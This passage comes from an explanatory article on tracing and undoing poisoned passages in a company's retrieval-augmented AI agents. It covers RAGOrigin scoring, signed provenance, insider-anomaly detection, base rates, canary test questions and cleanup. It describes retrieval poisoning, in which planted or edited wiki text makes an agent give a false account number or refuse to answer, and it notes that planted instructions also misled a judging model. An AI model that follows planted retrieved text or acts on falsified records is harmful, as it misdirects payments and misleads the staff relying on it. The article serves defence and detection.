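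*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents the later method, RAGOrigin. It ranks the passages by similarity to the question, divides them into groups of five, and has the model answer the question from one group at a time. It keeps adding groups until only half of them produce the reported answer. If the first group produces that answer and the second doesn't, it stops there, with ten suspect passages.

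RAGOrigin then gives each suspect passage $u$ three scores. $ES$ is its similarity to the question according to the retriever. $SC$ measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage, and $GC$ how well it can predict the wrong answer. After putting the scores on a common scale, marked by the bars, the software averages them:

$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

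A clustering algorithm splits the suspect passages into two groups by this average and identifies the higher-scoring group as the source of the bad answer. Investigators don't have to choose a threshold or know how many passages the attacker planted.

Across nine attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin found almost all the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine ones. RAGForensics did about as well against attacks that produce a false answer, but it missed 54–87% of the planted passages in four attacks that make a system refuse to answer, as Eve's confidentiality claim did to Copilot. The instructions in those passages also misled the model judging them.

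Tracing one wrong answer with RAGOrigin took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees, excluding the cost of the machine. Zhang and colleagues report similar time and cost for RAGForensics.

RAGOrigin still missed at most 2% of the planted passages in a test where an insider, a malicious content administrator, deleted every passage containing the correct answer. That is encouraging, but the administrator had planted new passages, whereas the contractor in the example changed one number on a genuine page. RAGOrigin might well identify that page, but deleting it would also remove everything true on it. The company needs the edit history to reverse only the false change.

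Both methods search only the store's current contents. If the contractor has restored the correct number, the false passage is gone, and only the retrieval record and the page history can explain the payment. The methods also can't distinguish a planted passage from an honest memo that repeats it.

RAGOrigin also depends on honest reports. If an insider reports a correct answer as wrong, the software might wrongly flag the page that supports it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person verify the result before anyone removes a document.

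### What a digital signature proves

Some systems record where each passage came from before an agent reads it. D-RAG manages provenance and access to the store with a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can quietly change. According to Xu and colleagues, Proof-Carrying Answers extends cryptographic provenance from the stored evidence to the finished answer.

*RAGtrap*, by Kapelinski and Kreutz, is aimed at recovery. When a passage enters the store, the software saves a signed entry with the passage's source and its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. If the company learns that a source is compromised, it can find and remove only the passages from that source.

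To sign a text, the author's software combines it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that exactly this text was signed with that secret key. If someone later changes one digit, the check fails. A valid signature shows who wrote the account number, as long as only that person controls the secret key.

The calculation doesn't compare the number with the supplier's real account. The contractor can therefore sign a false number, and an intruder who controls the contractor's account may be able to sign with the contractor's key. *Blockchain-Enhanced RAG via Committee-Based Credibility Scoring* (2026) notes this limit in one earlier protocol, which treats a passage as trustworthy if it is unmodified and traceable to a registered source.

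A company could also track how reliable each author has been. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) does this for whole data sources with a public scoreboard. But an employee with years of accurate edits would still have an excellent score when making their first false one.

### Does one false edit look abnormal?

Insider-detection software looks for unusual behaviour in activity logs. It typically adds up what each person did each day, such as logins, emails, websites visited and files opened. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks, while others learn each person's normal pattern and measure how far a new day departs from it:

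$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is today's count, $\mu$ is the person's average and $\sigma$ is the usual variation (the standard deviation). If an employee averages 20 file openings a day, with a standard deviation of 10, opening 400 gives a $z$ of 38, which any detector would flag. If the same employee averages 12 wiki edits a day, with a standard deviation of 4, a thirteenth edit gives a $z$ of 0.25, whether the new account number it adds is true or false.

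Companies rarely release their logs, so measuring how well these detectors work is hard. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate three companies, each with 20 employees, for a month. One developed a game, one designed an investment fund and one managed medical records. Some of the simulated employees carried out attacks alongside their normal work. Five security experts rated the logs 4.20 out of 5 for realism, compared with 1.78 for CERT's older artificial dataset.

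The researchers trained and tested four detectors on each dataset. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were real (precision) with the share of attacks detected (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 scores were 0.69–0.82 on the simulated companies and 0.91–0.96 on the CERT data. The paper's abstract gives an average of 0.83 for the simulated companies, which is higher than any of the individual results. At the technology company, the best-scoring detector caught 95% of attacks, but 27% of its alarms were false.

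Detectors did much worse in a company they hadn't been trained on. After training on the CERT data, three of the four detectors labelled every case in the simulated companies as an attack. Only about 30% of those cases were attacks, and even that share is far higher than any real company would have.

*Chimera* simulates 15 attacks involving theft, sabotage, fraud and data leaks, and describes none of them as an edit meant to mislead an AI agent. It therefore provides little evidence about the contractor's edit, which would probably be harder to detect than a large theft because it adds little to the day's totals. Monitoring may work better against a compromised account, since an intruder may sign in from a new device or at an unusual hour.

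### The base-rate problem

Suppose staff make 5,000 edits a day and one edit a year is malicious, which may be generous given how few employees are known to misuse their access. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless edits would produce

$$5{,}000 \times 365 \times 0.01 = 18{,}250$$

false alarms a year, or 50 a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take two and a half hours a day. The larger problem is attention, because a reviewer who has dismissed thousands of alarms is likely to dismiss the real one too.

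The company can limit alerts to pages that feed payments or security decisions. The table assumes that these pages receive 50 edits a day, two of which change an account number or an access rule, and that the detector always catches the malicious edit.

| What the company monitors | Edits a year | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page | 1,825,000 | 18,250 | 1 in 18,251 |
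| Pages that feed payments or security decisions | 18,250 | about 183 | about 1 in 184 |
| Account numbers and access rules on those pages | 730 | about 7 | about 1 in 8 |

With so few edits, the company may not need a detector. Reviewing all 50 edits to the sensitive pages would take two and a half hours a day, the same as reviewing the company-wide alarms, and wouldn't depend on a detector flagging suspicious ones. For the two edits that change an account number or an access rule, someone could also confirm the change with the supplier or the system's owner.

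The narrower approach misses malicious edits to pages outside the list. Staff may not know which pages matter, since an agent could take bank details from old meeting minutes. The retrieval and action records show which pages agents read before making payments, so the company can add those pages to the list or stop payment agents from reading them.

### Test questions with known answers

A company can also monitor the agent's answers by keeping a list of important questions with verified answers, such as the printing supplier's account number, and asking the agent these questions after the index changes. If an answer no longer matches, someone checks why. Unlike a search for abnormal behaviour, this can catch an edit that looks ordinary, including an honest mistake.

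The verified answers have to be stored where page editors can't change them. The tests should use several wordings of each question and run with the permissions of different users, because a page that only the clerk can open won't affect an answer given to an administrator. They also need to run soon after each edit, or they could miss a false number that someone planted and removed between two tests.

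Running the full list of 200 questions, each in three wordings, after every edit would require three million answers a day at 5,000 edits a day. The software can instead compare each edited passage with the stored question vectors and ask only the questions for which the passage ranks among the top results before or after the edit. Also running the full list once an hour would add 14,400 answers a day.

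Genuine changes will also trigger alerts. When the supplier changes banks, someone has to confirm the new account number and update the expected answer. The method covers only the facts on the list, so it suits a few hundred payment details and security rules better than a whole wiki.

### Removing the false text

Once the company has confirmed a false edit, it should try to recall any payments, suspend the account if necessary, and save the relevant logs and page versions before reversing the edit. Restoring the whole wiki from a backup made 16 days earlier would discard about 80,000 other edits at the rate assumed above, so it is better to reverse only the false edit and keep later corrections to the same page.

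Correcting a page doesn't immediately correct the agent's answers. Copilot kept using deleted documents for a short time, and other copies of the old content can last longer. Some assistants reuse saved answers to common questions. An open conversation may still have the old passage in its context, and an agent may have saved the number in its memory. The company has to update the index, clear the saved answers, close affected conversations and delete the memory notes.

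The investigation's forward search lists derived documents, such as the budget memo. Their owners should correct them and note the reason, since silently deleting a memo could leave colleagues relying on printed or emailed copies. Everyone who received an affected answer also needs the correct number. Rerunning the relevant test questions then shows whether the agent still finds the false number anywhere.

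Some actions can't be reversed this way. The bank may be unable to recover the money, and a security reviewer who closed the report of a real flaw because of a false record has to reopen it. The company can use the action record to find which decisions to revisit, though it won't include decisions people made on their own after reading an answer.

### Limits on monitoring employees

Retrieval logs are sensitive because they show what employees ask. Someone might ask the company assistant about parental leave, a medical condition or how to report a manager. Software that flags unusual behaviour may also flag people who are ill or have changed their working hours.

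The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to collect such data only for a specific, lawful purpose, to collect no more than they need for that purpose, and to keep it no longer than necessary. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an employee whose employer had monitored his messages. It told national courts to consider whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method was available.

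Labour law can give staff a say as well. In Germany, the works council, elected by employees, has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. US employers generally have more freedom, but New York State requires them to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. A company with staff in several places may therefore need different settings for each.

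Monitoring sensitive pages is easier to justify than profiling everyone who uses the wiki. An alert for every changed bank account number doesn't require a record of anyone's working habits, and it produces far fewer false alarms. The company can restrict access to the retrieval logs and require two people to approve a search for a named employee.

Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. If the company deletes them after 30 days, an investigation that starts in May can't identify everyone who received a false number in March. One compromise is to delete the text of questions and answers early but keep the user, time and page versions longer. The company could then warn the people affected without keeping a lasting record of what they asked.
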